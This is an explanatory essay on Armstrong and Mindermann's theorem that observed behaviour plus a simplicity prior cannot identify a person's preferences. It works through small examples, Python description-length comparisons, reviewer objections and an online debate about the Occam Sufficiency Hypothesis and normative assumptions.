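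That is a conjecture, and a rough count of bits does not settle it. Suppose psychologists agreed on a list of 200 biases and described each with ten eight-bit numbers. The list would take 16,000 bits, less than the dinner survey. If the numbers differed for every combination of the ten yes-or-no facts about Amina's circumstances, the list would take about 16 million bits. Which figure is closer depends on how well a description of people's errors in one situation applies to others. The work on foresight is weak evidence for the higher figure, because one planning depth per person was not enough even for crossing a road. The model needed a network that adjusts the depth to a situation described by 113 numbers.

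The experiments concern grid worlds, robot arms, a moon lander and roads, and none tests a small error model across the full range of human decisions. In most of them, the researchers had written the reward themselves, so they could check whether an error model had correctly identified which actions were mistakes. No such record of the right answer exists for decisions such as whether to change careers or have children. A small error model might still be correct for these decisions, but its designers could not confirm this by comparing its predictions with what people do.

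## Can observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity reveal what a person wants?

If designers can't confirm an error model by checking its predictions, they might leave the system to find one. Armstrong and Mindermann study this option under assumptions that favour the system. It is given a person's complete policy, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and is also given how the environment responds to every action. It can consider every possible planner and reward function, and it favours short explanations over long ones. They prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, and that every policy has some absurd explanations that are almost as short as the shortest one.

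### One day, two choices

Dora works every morning and rests every evening. Her friends say she wants to work at both times but is too tired by the evening. This is the intended decomposition of her policy, meaning the one people would accept as a fair account of her goals and mistakes.

Her policy π is to work in the morning and rest in the evening. The reward function R gives work a score of 1 and rest a score of 0 at both times. The planner p picks the higher-scoring action in the morning, but in the evening it returns "rest" whatever the scores are. Applied to R, the planner reproduces what she does, so p(R) = π.

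The general framework has a list of situations, a finite list of actions, scores between −1 and 1, and one definite action for each situation. These restrictions matter little, because a "situation" can include the person's entire history.

### Any reward function fits any policy

Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given.

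The second half of the theorem starts from the planner. If a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. Dora's behaviour would rule out a planner that never works in the morning, but not a perfectly rational planner, since she might like working in the morning and resting in the evening.

Suppose each of the four combinations of time and action in Dora's case scores −1, 0 or 1, which gives 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners. For any reward function, 4⁸⁰ planners, or a quarter of the total, return her actual policy. If we consider all planners equally likely, her behaviour has a probability of one quarter under every reward function. Observing it therefore leaves each reward function as likely as before.

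The system can learn about R only if it treats some planners as more likely than others before it observes the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. Here the facts are what Dora does, and the missing premise is how her wants lead to her actions.

This problem is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which remains even if the planner is known. Adding a constant to all of Dora's scores, or doubling them, is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. Other reward functions favour the same policy in one environment but different policies in another, and a system can tell many of these apart by watching a rational person in more environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works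 out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the common models of behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out conditions, including predictable consequences of actions and a reward that depends only on the situation, under which one method leaves only an added constant undetermined. But with an unknown planner, more environments don't help, because Dora's policy already includes what she would do in all of them.

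Even an agent's full program may not show what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer flips a switch, then presses a second button until the observer flips it back. Three interpretations fit this program. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case flipping the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button gives it pleasure.

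### Five accounts of Dora's day

A degenerate decomposition reproduces a person's behaviour but gives no useful information about their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann build three from any policy. The table lists these with the intended decomposition and its negation. The last column shows which morning and evening schedule scores highest under each reward function.

| Account of Dora | Reward function | Planner | Her mistakes | Best schedule |
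|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to work (intended) | Work 1, rest 0 | Picks the higher score in the morning, always rests in the evening | Resting in the evening | Work, work |
| Wants nothing | 0 for everything | Returns her policy whatever the scores | None | All equal |
| Wants her routine | 1 for what she does, 0 for the alternative | Picks the higher score | None | Work, rest |
| Hates her routine | −1 for what she does, 0 for the alternative | Picks the lower score | Both choices | Rest, work |
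| Hates work | Work −1, rest 0 | Picks the lower score in the morning, always rests in the evening | Working in the morning | Rest, rest |

In the paper's notation, "wants nothing" is the pair (p_π, 0), where p_π is the indifferent planner from the proof of Theorem 1. "Wants her routine" is (p_g, R_π), where p_g is the greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate score, and R_π is the reward for doing whatever π does. "Hates her routine" is (−p_g, −R_π), with both parts negated.

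The negative of a planner p flips the sign of every score before planning, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Negating the reward function as well flips the signs back and leaves the behaviour unchanged. Negating both parts of the intended decomposition (p, R) gives (−p, −R), which is "Hates work".

A system that adopted the intended decomposition might take over some of Dora's chores so she had energy left in the evening. If it inferred that she wants nothing, it would have no reason to prefer one action over another, and its treatment of her would depend on how it broke ties. If it inferred that she wants her routine, it would protect the routine and never try to improve it, which is the mimicry Christiano describes.

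The negated accounts are more dangerous. A system that thought Dora hated her routine would try to reverse everything she does. If her routine included looking both ways before crossing a road, the system would try to stop her from looking. If it thought she hated work, it would keep her from working even in the morning. Together, the five accounts can justify any of the four possible schedules, and no observation of Dora could show which account is right.

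### How much can a wrong guess cost?

A cautious system might try to choose a policy that does reasonably well whatever Dora wants. Regret measures how well this works. It is the reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one.

This example uses only two of the accounts, "wants to work" and "hates work". When the system has her work at both times, the regret is 0 if she wants to work and 2 if she hates it. When it has her rest at both times, these values are reversed. When she works once and rests once, the regret is 1 either way. The two regrets add up to 2 for every schedule, so the larger one is always at least 1, half of the worst possible regret.

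The same argument works in general. Let V_R(ρ) be the total reward that a policy ρ can expect under R. Whatever ρ earns under R, it loses under −R, so the two values cancel and

Reg(ρ, R) + Reg(ρ, −R) = (highest V_R) − (lowest V_R)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on ρ. For the R that makes it largest, it equals the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. At least one of the two regrets on the left must be at least half of this. By Theorem 1, R and −R both fit the observed behaviour, so the system can't rule out either.

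Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies systems that receive rewards through a faulty signal. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The shower reading may be false, or the false reading may be the one it gets for baking cakes. For every true reward and every fault, there is an opposite reward with an opposite fault that produces identical readings. Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the signal and the truth. In Dora's case, the planner corresponds to the fault and her behaviour to the reading.

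*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a similar theorem and an example that reaches the bound exactly. In the example, only one of two states has any reward, but it could be either. A system that minimizes its worst-case loss alternates between them and loses half of the attainable value.

In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal, but the theorem guarantees only half the maximum. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how a system would do with a typical person. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, saw little new in this part because it followed so closely from work by Everitt and colleagues, and considered the simplicity result the main contribution.

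### Why short explanations include the absurd ones

A preference for simplicity usually solves problems of this kind. Infinitely many curves pass through five points on a graph, but if the points lie on a straight line, the line is the natural explanation. A simplicity prior would also remove nearly all of the 4⁸¹ planners in Dora's case, since most of them are patternless tables that take about 162 bits to write. But it would not remove the degenerate planners, because they can be described without such a table.

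Suppose a Python program defines a planner `p`, a reward function `R` and a list of possible actions `A`. Adding any one of these lines to the end replaces the planner and reward function with new ones that produce the same behaviour:

| New decomposition | Line to add | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | `p,R=lambda Q,x=p(R):x,lambda s,a:0` | 34 |
| Wants the routine | `p,R=lambda Q:lambda s:max(A,key=lambda a:Q(s,a)),lambda s,a,x=p(R):a==x(s)` | 74 |
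| Hates the routine | `p,R=lambda Q:lambda s:min(A,key=lambda a:Q(s,a)),lambda s,a,x=p(R):-(a==x(s))` | 77 |
| Negation of the original | `p,R=lambda Q,p=p:p(lambda s,a:-Q(s,a)),lambda s,a,R=R:-R(s,a)` | 61 |

In the first three lines, `p(R)` computes the person's policy from whatever decomposition the program started with. The first line defines a planner that returns this policy for any reward function, and a reward function that is always 0. The second line defines a planner that picks the highest-scoring action, and a reward function that gives 1 to the action the policy would take and 0 to the others.

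Proposition 7 of Armstrong and Mindermann follows almost at once. Take the shortest program for any decomposition of the policy, and call its length m. No compatible decomposition can have a description shorter than m. Adding one of the first three lines gives a program for a degenerate decomposition, so

m ≤ K(degenerate decomposition) ≤ m + c

The longest of these lines adds 546 bits, at seven bits per character and counting the line break, so c is at most 546 in this version of Python. If the shortest decomposition of a person's policy took ten million bits, the degenerate ones would be at most about 0.005 per cent longer. Dora's two-choice policy is too small to show this, because it takes only two bits to specify, far fewer than any added line.

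The argument does not depend on what the shortest decomposition contains. Even if it included an excellent model of human psychology, with fatigue, habits and all the other sources of error correctly placed, the added line would keep the model as a way of computing behaviour and discard its account of what the person wants.

Proposition 8 concerns the last line of the table. Negating both parts of a decomposition adds at most 434 bits to its description length. Negating them again restores the original, so the original is also at most 434 bits longer than its negation. The two description lengths therefore differ by at most 434 bits.

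The difference can even be zero. A program for the intended account of Dora might define her reward function as `a=="work"`, which Python treats as 1 for work and 0 for rest, and use `max` to pick the better action in the morning. Changing "work" to "rest" and `max` to `min` produces a planner that picks the worse action, paired with a preference for rest. Dora behaves exactly as before, and the program has exactly the same number of characters. (The new scores are the negated ones plus 1, and adding a constant doesn't affect any comparison between schedules.)

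An explanation in which people do the opposite of what they want may be stranger than one in which they pursue it, but it need not have a longer description. A program can search for the lowest score as easily as for the highest.

### Which languages are reasonable?

Both propositions depend on the language used to measure program length. If a language were designed to give the intended decomposition the program "0" and every other decomposition a very long program, a simplicity prior would select the intended one.

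To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of the operations that the four added lines perform ever increases the description length of a planner and reward function by more than c. A language is reasonable if c is intuitively low. The operations are simple steps, such as applying a planner to a reward function, searching for the highest score or changing a sign, and any ordinary programming language can express them briefly.

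Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, because applying a fixed operation to an object adds at most a fixed number of bits to its description. So the definition excludes a language only if we judge its c too large. In the language designed around "0", c would be very large, since flipping two signs would turn a one-character program into a very long one.

The NIPS reviewer objected that the corresponding constant in the submitted version could be large, and asked for an upper bound. The Python lines give one, but only for Python. They don't show that Python is the right language for measuring the simplicity of explanations of people, and there may be no neutral way to decide that. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to identify natural computers by letting all possible computers emulate one another at random, expecting unnatural ones to be hard to emulate.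 He proved that this process has no stable long-run distribution, and gave reasons to think that other attempts to remove the dependence on the choice of computer must also fail.

This dependence is tolerable for ordinary prediction. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains, compression and prediction work with any universal language. A poor choice slows learning, but enough data can correct it. The decompositions of Dora's policy, however, all make the same predictions, so no amount of data will change whatever preference the language gives one over another at the start.

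### Does it help to count running time?

Description length seems to favour the "wants the routine" account unfairly because it ignores running time. The greedy planner scores every action to find the best one, and the reward function recomputes the person's policy each time. With 1,000 possible actions, this takes about 1,000 times as long as computing the policy once.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider Levin's measure Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and a stricter measure, KT, which adds the running time itself.

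By Proposition 10, "wants nothing" stays near the minimum under both. Its planner computes the policy once and doesn't use the reward function, so it takes hardly any longer than the policy itself.

For the two decompositions based on the routine, the proposition also assumes that a planner can read the source code of the program that computes the reward. An ordinary planner can only get scores from the reward function. With access to the code, a modified greedy planner can check whether the reward function has the standard form "run this policy and give 1 to the action it returns". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and returns the same action; otherwise, it searches through the actions as usual. It always returns the same output as the ordinary greedy planner but avoids the repeated computation. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

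The assumption makes little difference under Kt, where a thousandfold slowdown adds only about ten bits. It matters a great deal under KT, and someone who rejects it could use KT to justify discarding both decompositions, though "wants nothing" would remain. Proposition 10 doesn't cover the negation of the intended decomposition, but the two versions of Dora's program search through the same actions and make the same comparisons, so counting time does not distinguish them.

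Other restrictions on complexity have similar gaps. A limit on the complexity of the reward function alone allows "wants nothing", which has the simplest possible reward function. A limit on the complexity of the planner alone allows the greedy planner and its negative. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard cases, but not every mixture of them. For example, Dora might want nothing in the morning and work only because her planner returns "work", then rest in the evening because she is rewarded for doing what she does. In a richer example, dividing up situations this way could split the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

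From such examples, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that no form of simplicity seems sufficient. That is a reasonable guess, but they prove it only for particular measures. In a note introducing Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every method that machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he still considers it suggestive. The nearly arbitrary rewards that his neural network learned in the 2019 experiments offer some support for the broader conclusion.

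### What the propositions leave open

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate decompositions are within c bits of the minimum. This would hold whether the intended decomposition were much longer than the degenerate ones, about as long, or shorter by up to c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it is much longer, but they present this as a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

The difference matters because a gap of 546 bits is tiny beside a description of ten million bits, but under a simplicity prior it corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁶⁴ to one. If the intended decomposition were shorter than every other by that much, a system using the prior would almost certainly choose it. The NIPS reviewer raised a related worry about the submitted version, in which the number of decompositions that might be simpler than the degenerate ones grew exponentially with the constant.

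By Kolmogorov's estimate, though, another reasonable programming language might reverse a lead of this size. Designers who relied on such a lead would be letting their choice of language determine what they conclude people want.

Schwarzer and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that simplicity is insufficient to recover an agent's true preferences in general. For the degenerate decompositions, that claim is only as strong as the conjecture, unless one also counts the sensitivity to language. The claim doesn't depend on the conjecture for the negated decomposition, because an account of a person with the opposite goals is almost the same length as the intended account, however long that is. Proposition 8 does not establish which is shorter.

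## Is the sensible account of a person really more complex than the degenerate ones?

Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the intended decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that, in a reasonable language, the description length of a reasonable decomposition of a human policy is more than c bits above the minimum (Conjecture 9). A decomposition is "reasonable" if it fits people's judgements about when they are being rational. The degenerate decompositions are within c bits of the minimum (Proposition 7), so if the conjecture is true, they are all shorter than the intended one.

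The case for the conjecture is mostly qualitative. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who could formally define "reasonable" would probably have solved the whole problem already.

### Three reasons to expect a long description

One reason is that judgements about bias contain a lot of detail. For anchoring, a full account must include how far irrelevant digits move each person's offers, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also determine how far the person falls short of the best policy in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this kind of judgement to social skills, which feel simple to people but are very hard to write as a program.

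This reason is weaker than it looks, because the system already has the person's complete policy. If somebody tells the system that Amina's offers for wine are a weighted average of the wine's worth to her and some irrelevant digits, it can work out both the worth and the weight from two offers. The system can therefore get the numbers from her behaviour, and lacks only the judgement that the digits are irrelevant. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this, and say the key question is whether a reasonable decomposition needs information beyond the policy.

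They support this with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary. In a 1984 study that they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the standard axioms of decision theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of the questions can affect how people judge their own values. A decomposition therefore contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and how the issue was presented to them.

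But a system may not need to reproduce one particular person's judgements. Suppose people classify a thousand kinds of behaviour as mistakes or not, and agree about 900 of them. The other 100 leave 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable decompositions, so specifying a particular one could take 100 bits more than specifying the policy. If any of these decompositions would do, the system doesn't need those 100 bits. The remaining question is whether the 900 agreed judgements follow from behaviour, and disagreement about the other 100 is not evidence either way.

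The remaining reason is that people have long looked for a simple method without finding one. Economists have inferred preferences by assuming that people choose what they want, but a person who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Philosophers have proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, but nobody has defined the procedure precisely enough to run it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative, not a proof. The record is better evidence that a method is hard to find than that its specification would be long.

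A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour with few supporting facts and no experiment involving people.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

A critic who debated the paper with Armstrong online accepts the proof about degenerate decompositions but not the case for Conjecture 9. The critic instead proposes the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended decomposition is the shortest way to generate the policy.

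This hypothesis is consistent with Proposition 7. A program for "wants nothing" still has to compute Dora's policy. If the shortest way to do that is to apply the intended planner to the intended reward function, the program will contain both of them, plus an extra line that discards the reward function. In the Python version, that line takes 245 bits. The degenerate account would then be slightly longer than the intended one, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the intended one first. This would be true however complicated the intended account was, since the degenerate accounts would contain the same complications.

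The critic also objects that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much, because it would apply equally well to physics. Let L be the laws of physics, C the initial conditions of the universe and E the complete history of events, so that L(C) = E. This equation also has degenerate solutions. C could be empty and L could specify all of E, or C could contain all of E and L could do nothing. Either solution can use the shortest program for E, so it is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair of laws and conditions.

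The reasons for Conjecture 9 have counterparts in physics. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, and they contain information that the history lacks, such as what would have happened in other circumstances. Physicists have been searching for them for centuries. Yet most philosophers of science would not conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

A degenerate theory of physics would be unreliable for working out what would have happened if things had been different. The critic's example is posting nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the law is that E happens whatever the initial conditions are, posting the codes would have changed nothing.

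Rohin Shah partly accepted the parallel. He doubts that simplicity and accurate predictions alone would select laws that answer such questions correctly. Armstrong rejected it. He thinks predicting events, including hypothetical ones, is equivalent to working out a person's complete policy, and that dividing the policy into a planner and a reward function is a separate step. With unlimited data and reasoning power, physicists could finish their work, but somebody studying Dora would still have to decide which of her choices were mistakes. The critic replied that physicists who knew every event would still want to separate laws from initial conditions.

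Another commenter pointed out a difference that seems more important. The same physical laws apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains a huge number of examples of how they turn one state into the next. Dora's planner has been applied to only one reward function, which nobody can observe directly. Shah's 2019 experiments supplied the missing kind of example artificially by giving the neural network the true rewards for half of the tasks.

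The critic is right that a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. But the success of simple explanations in physics is weak evidence that simplicity would work for preferences, since physicists have far more examples of what they are trying to infer.

### The bias function and the two compressed files

Armstrong's main reply concerns how much information each decomposition contains. In each situation, take the score of the action the person chooses and subtract the highest score available. The result is 0 if the person makes the best immediate choice, and negative otherwise. This is the bias function, B. For the five accounts of Dora's day it has these values:

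| Account of Dora | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to work (intended) | 0 | −1 |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wants her routine | 0 | 0 |
| Hates her routine | −1 | −1 |
| Hates work | −1 | 0 |

In each of the three degenerate accounts, the bias function has the same value in every situation, so it takes hardly any bits to describe, even for a person with millions of situations. The intended account of a real person has a much more complicated bias function, because it has to distinguish biases, such as anchoring, from behavior that isn't biased, such as paying more for chocolate that tastes better.

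A program for the intended decomposition can compute both the policy π and the bias function with a few extra lines. If those lines take at most C bits,

K(intended decomposition) ≥ K(π, B) − C

An earlier version of the paper by Armstrong and Mindermann used this inequality to prove a conditional version of the conjecture. Under its assumptions about the language, the three degenerate decompositions take at most 4C bits more than the policy. The intended one is therefore longer than all of them if

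K(π, B) > K(π) + 5C

If C were 100 bits, the bias function would have to add more than 500 bits to the description of the policy.

The theorem does not show that any real person's bias function meets this condition. Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann called the condition a strong assumption without a justification, and thought the factor of 5 seemed contrived to make the proof work. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The published paper presents the claim as a conjecture.

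In the online debate, Armstrong explained the argument with two perfectly compressed files. The first unpacks into one picture, and the second unpacks into the same picture plus a large, complicated one. The second file must be bigger unless the extra picture can be derived easily from the shared one. The shared picture represents a person's behaviour, and the extra one represents the facts about bias.

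The critic answered that this assumes its own conclusion. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the intended decomposition compresses to about the same size as behaviour alone, so the extra picture does follow from the shared one. Armstrong conceded there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but he said this claim needs support and took the failure to find such a method as evidence against it.

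Armstrong also described how one could get from behaviour to the intended account if the two had similar description lengths. One would run all programs up to a certain length in parallel and list those that generate the policy. If the list has n entries, about log₂ n bits are enough to pick out the intended account. When the intended account is close in length to the shortest, the list is short and the choice takes few bits. The hypothesis of similar description lengths therefore implies that a complete record of behaviour, together with a few extra bits, determines which of a person's actions are mistakes. Conjecture 9 requires the opposite, that K(B | π) is large, and nobody has proved either claim.

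### When is "always rational" the shorter explanation?

Armstrong later stated the argument more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He claimed that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy. A commenter doubted this, because human behaviour also contains a lot of information, much of it irrelevant to what people want. The reply was that the hypothesis "humans are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

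That is true in some cases. Here are two Python programs for Amina's offers after she sees the digits `d`. The function `R` gives what the wine is worth to her, and the planner `p` turns that value into an offer.

| Account of Amina | Program | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| The digits bias her offer | `R=lambda d:20` and `p=lambda R:lambda d:.8*R(d)+d/5` | 44 |
| The digits change what the wine is worth to her | `R=lambda d:16+d/5` and `p=lambda R:R` | 29 |

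Both programs reproduce Amina's earlier offers, £18 after the number 10 and £34 after the number 90. The program that treats her as making no mistakes is 15 characters (105 bits) shorter, because it moves the number's effect into the reward function and needs almost no planner. A simplicity prior would favour it by about 4 × 10³¹ to one, and a system that used it might show Amina large numbers to make her wine more valuable to her.

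Other mistakes are harder to move into the reward function. Suppose Boris wants to get out of a maze but never thinks more than three steps ahead. The intended account consists of the exit's location and a three-step search. An account in which he wants to make all his wrong turns has to compute those turns, and the shortest way to do that is probably the same three-step search for the exit. This account would then contain the intended one, as the critic suggests. Similarly, the standard method that Banerjee and colleagues tested could not properly reproduce a driver's failure to notice ice by adding a reward for driving on it.

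People make both kinds of mistake, so whether the intended account is shorter may depend on which kind is more common and how much each adds to the length.

### The negated account

Another of Armstrong's replies would work even if the intended decomposition were the shortest. By Proposition 8, the account in which Dora hates work and plans badly is almost the same length as the one in which she wants to work, so a simplicity prior can't reliably choose between them.

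The critic thinks this argument also proves too much. Any scientific theory could be replaced by a version with two parts reversed so that the changes cancel out, and if that were a problem, Occam's razor would be useless everywhere. Armstrong answered that Occam's razor does work in other fields, and that this shows inferring preferences is different.

Physics and preference inference differ in how people use the result. If physicists swapped the signs of all charges and adjusted their equations to match, their predictions would stay the same. A participant in the debate noted that in L(C) = E we mostly want to know E, whereas in p(R) = π we want to know R. A system that infers "Dora hates work" will act for her using its own planner, which is good at maximising rewards, rather than Dora's reversed one, so the two reversals no longer cancel out.

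### What the two cases look like in bits

The following lengths are invented, but they show how much depends on which conjecture is right:

| | If Conjecture 9 is true | If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| Intended decomposition | 1,300 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Its negation | 1,310 bits | 1,010 bits |
| A degenerate decomposition | 1,020 bits | 1,020 bits |

In the first case, the prior makes the degenerate decomposition 2²⁸⁰ (about 2 × 10⁸⁴) times as probable as the intended one, and observing more behaviour would not change this ratio.

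In the second case, the prior favours the intended decomposition by about a million to one over the degenerate one and by about 1,000 to one over its negation. The margin over the negation is only ten bits, less than two characters of Python, and another reasonable language could reverse it. If the margins were reliable, they would be good enough for many purposes.

A change of language could also reverse the 280-bit gap in the first case. A gap of tens of thousands of bits would be too large to reverse this way, but it would exist only if people's judgements about mistakes contained tens of thousands of bits that their behaviour does not determine.

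Shah also objected that there are probably many decompositions with about the same complexity as the correct one. If there are N of them and nothing links correctness to simplicity, the chance that the correct one is the shortest is 1/N. The critic replied that "similar complexity" is not "the same complexity". A rival made by adding a twist to the correct theory is always longer than the correct theory, so a search for the shortest would not choose the rival.

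That answer works against each rival separately, but the rivals' prior probabilities add up. If 5,000 of them were each ten bits longer than the intended decomposition, their combined probability would be nearly five times that of the intended one. If they were each a hundred bits longer, their combined probability would be negligible. Nobody knows how many close rivals there are for a real person.

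### What if no single reward drives behaviour?

Shah's more basic objection is that people may not work by maximising a reward at all. He finds it plausible that physics follows a simple law that stays the same whatever the starting state, but he would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads drove what they do.

If he is right, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe neurons and their connections without containing a planner or a reward function. The intended decomposition would then need an additional account of what the person wants, and the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis would probably be false. This would not establish Conjecture 9, because the additional account might be short.

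The critic also suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, despite rejecting the argument for Conjecture 9. One reason is that a strange program might generate a person's behaviour in fewer bits than any psychological explanation. It could simulate a simple universe whose inhabitants happen to write down that person's policy, then read out what they wrote. The critic thinks a prior that also penalises running time might avoid this problem.

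Another of the critic's examples is someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. We could say that this person does care and explain each failure separately, or we could give the much simpler explanation that the person wants to be seen as caring. The critic doesn't regard this as a clear failure of Occam's razor, because the simpler explanation may be true. But if the person does care and is merely disorganised, a system that preferred the simpler explanation would help with the person's reputation instead of the giving.

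The critic expects a better science of the brain to explain behaviour through many interacting components, with no obvious division into planner and reward. People would then have to argue about which components a system should serve and which it should improve on. With 20 components, assigning each one to the reward function or the planner would take only 20 bits, so the intended decomposition might be shorter than "wants nothing", which takes 245 extra bits in Python. But there would be about a million possible assignments, all of about the same length, so a simplicity prior would have little basis for choosing among them. With 10,000 components, an arbitrary assignment would take 10,000 bits, and the intended decomposition would probably also be far longer than "wants nothing".

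## What must be added before preferences can be learned?

The theorem also applies to people trying to understand each other. Everything Dora's friends have seen her do fits the account in which she hates work, but none of them would take that account seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions", as the paper calls them, concern which reward functions are more likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

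In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong points out that people often agree that somebody is angry, or that being drunk makes a person less rational. The agreement is imperfect but much better than chance. He therefore calls learning values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and proposes extracting the assumptions people already make instead of deriving them from first principles.

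People could all agree and still be wrong, but this matters less here than in most subjects, because the intended decomposition is defined as the one people would accept.

### An assumption people can't switch off

Theory of mind is the ability to see others as having wants, beliefs and failings. Armstrong argues that dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes is simple with a human theory of mind and complex without one. People can't switch theirs off, so the task always looks simple to them.

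Conditional description length makes this more precise. Let T be a program for human theory of mind, and (p, R) the intended decomposition of a policy π. One way to get from π to (p, R) is to write down T first and then use it, so

K(p, R | π) ≤ K(T | π) + K(p, R | π, T) + c

Suppose the left side is 10,000 bits and the last description length is only 10. Then T must supply about 9,990 bits that the behaviour does not. These figures are invented, but they show how a judgement can feel easy and still take a long program. T would be worth having because everyone can use the same one, so the total for a thousand people is about 20,000 bits instead of ten million.

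A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that people's methods of inferring preferences are just as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong conceded that extracting the methods is no easier, though he doesn't consider it impossible. He thinks it is worth trying because the methods, once found, would work for any person. Another commenter suggested that people understand others by simulating them, assuming only, roughly, that "other humans are like me". This assumption is very short for somebody with a human brain, but a machine without one can't use it.

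Without the shared assumptions, an observer can badly misjudge people's preferences. A discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* considers an alien who infers people's preferences from how they use energy. The alien notices profitable trades that people ignore, and unless it has a good model of human irrationality, it concludes that they don't want to be rich. One participant suggested pointing out a trade to someone, since a person who then takes it probably hadn't noticed it before. But the participant admitted that it's hard to find out what people have noticed, because they may have seen the trade long ago, taken a better one and forgotten.

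Armstrong expects T to be very hard to write, because skills that people find effortless often are (Moravec's paradox). A commenter replied that recognising cats in pictures was once hard to program too, and that general learning methods now do it better than any program written specially for cats. Armstrong accepted that such methods might learn theory of mind if trained on the right data (text written by people is one possible source), but said the data would still leave preferences underdefined. The cat comparison is fair up to a point, but people had to label the cats, and a label such as "this was a mistake" already contains a normative assumption.

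### What people say about themselves

Dora could tell the system that she wants to work in the evening but is too tired. A participant in the online debate about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argued that such remarks rule out the degenerate decompositions, because people who say "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" give information about which of their actions are mistakes. Physicists have no comparable evidence about which features of nature are laws.

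Armstrong replied that a statement is an act, and that the system still has to work out whether the statement is true and what its words refer to. He is formally right, because Dora's policy includes her answer to every question, so all five accounts of her day can reproduce those answers. In the account where she wants nothing, her planner makes her say she wants to work, just as it makes her rest in the evening.

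However, the assumption needed to use her words may be fairly short. "People usually say what they want, not the opposite" would favour the intended account over its negation, which simplicity can't reliably do. The difficulty is specifying the exceptions. People lie, they have blind spots about their own biases, and their view of themselves can change with the wording of the question. Clara's statement that she was sick of pizza also left the system unsure what to order.

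Armstrong thinks neuroscience could establish that people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias, though he admits this is closer to science fiction than to current practice. For now, a system that relies on people's statements needs a model of when they are sincere, and designers have to supply at least part of it.

### Alice's poker hand

A system could look at how people reach their decisions instead of asking them. Armstrong illustrates this with a poker hand he introduced in *Poker example: not deducing someone's preferences*. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or she can fold.

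She calls. Perhaps she wants the money. Perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to put him in a good mood by losing to him, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice:

| | How she estimates her chance of winning | When she calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | From her cards and the shared cards | If the chance is above 50% |
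| Alice wants Bob | From Bob's behaviour | If the chance is below 50% |

Both programs call, but someone who reads them can tell the two Alices apart.

More observation, such as seeing what Alice does after glimpsing Bob's cards or hearing what she tells her closest friends, would normally settle the matter too, but Armstrong argues that we would be interpreting this evidence with our usual assumptions about people. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money, though she wouldn't be human by our standards. Theorem 1 concerns only policies, so it doesn't apply if we can read the program.

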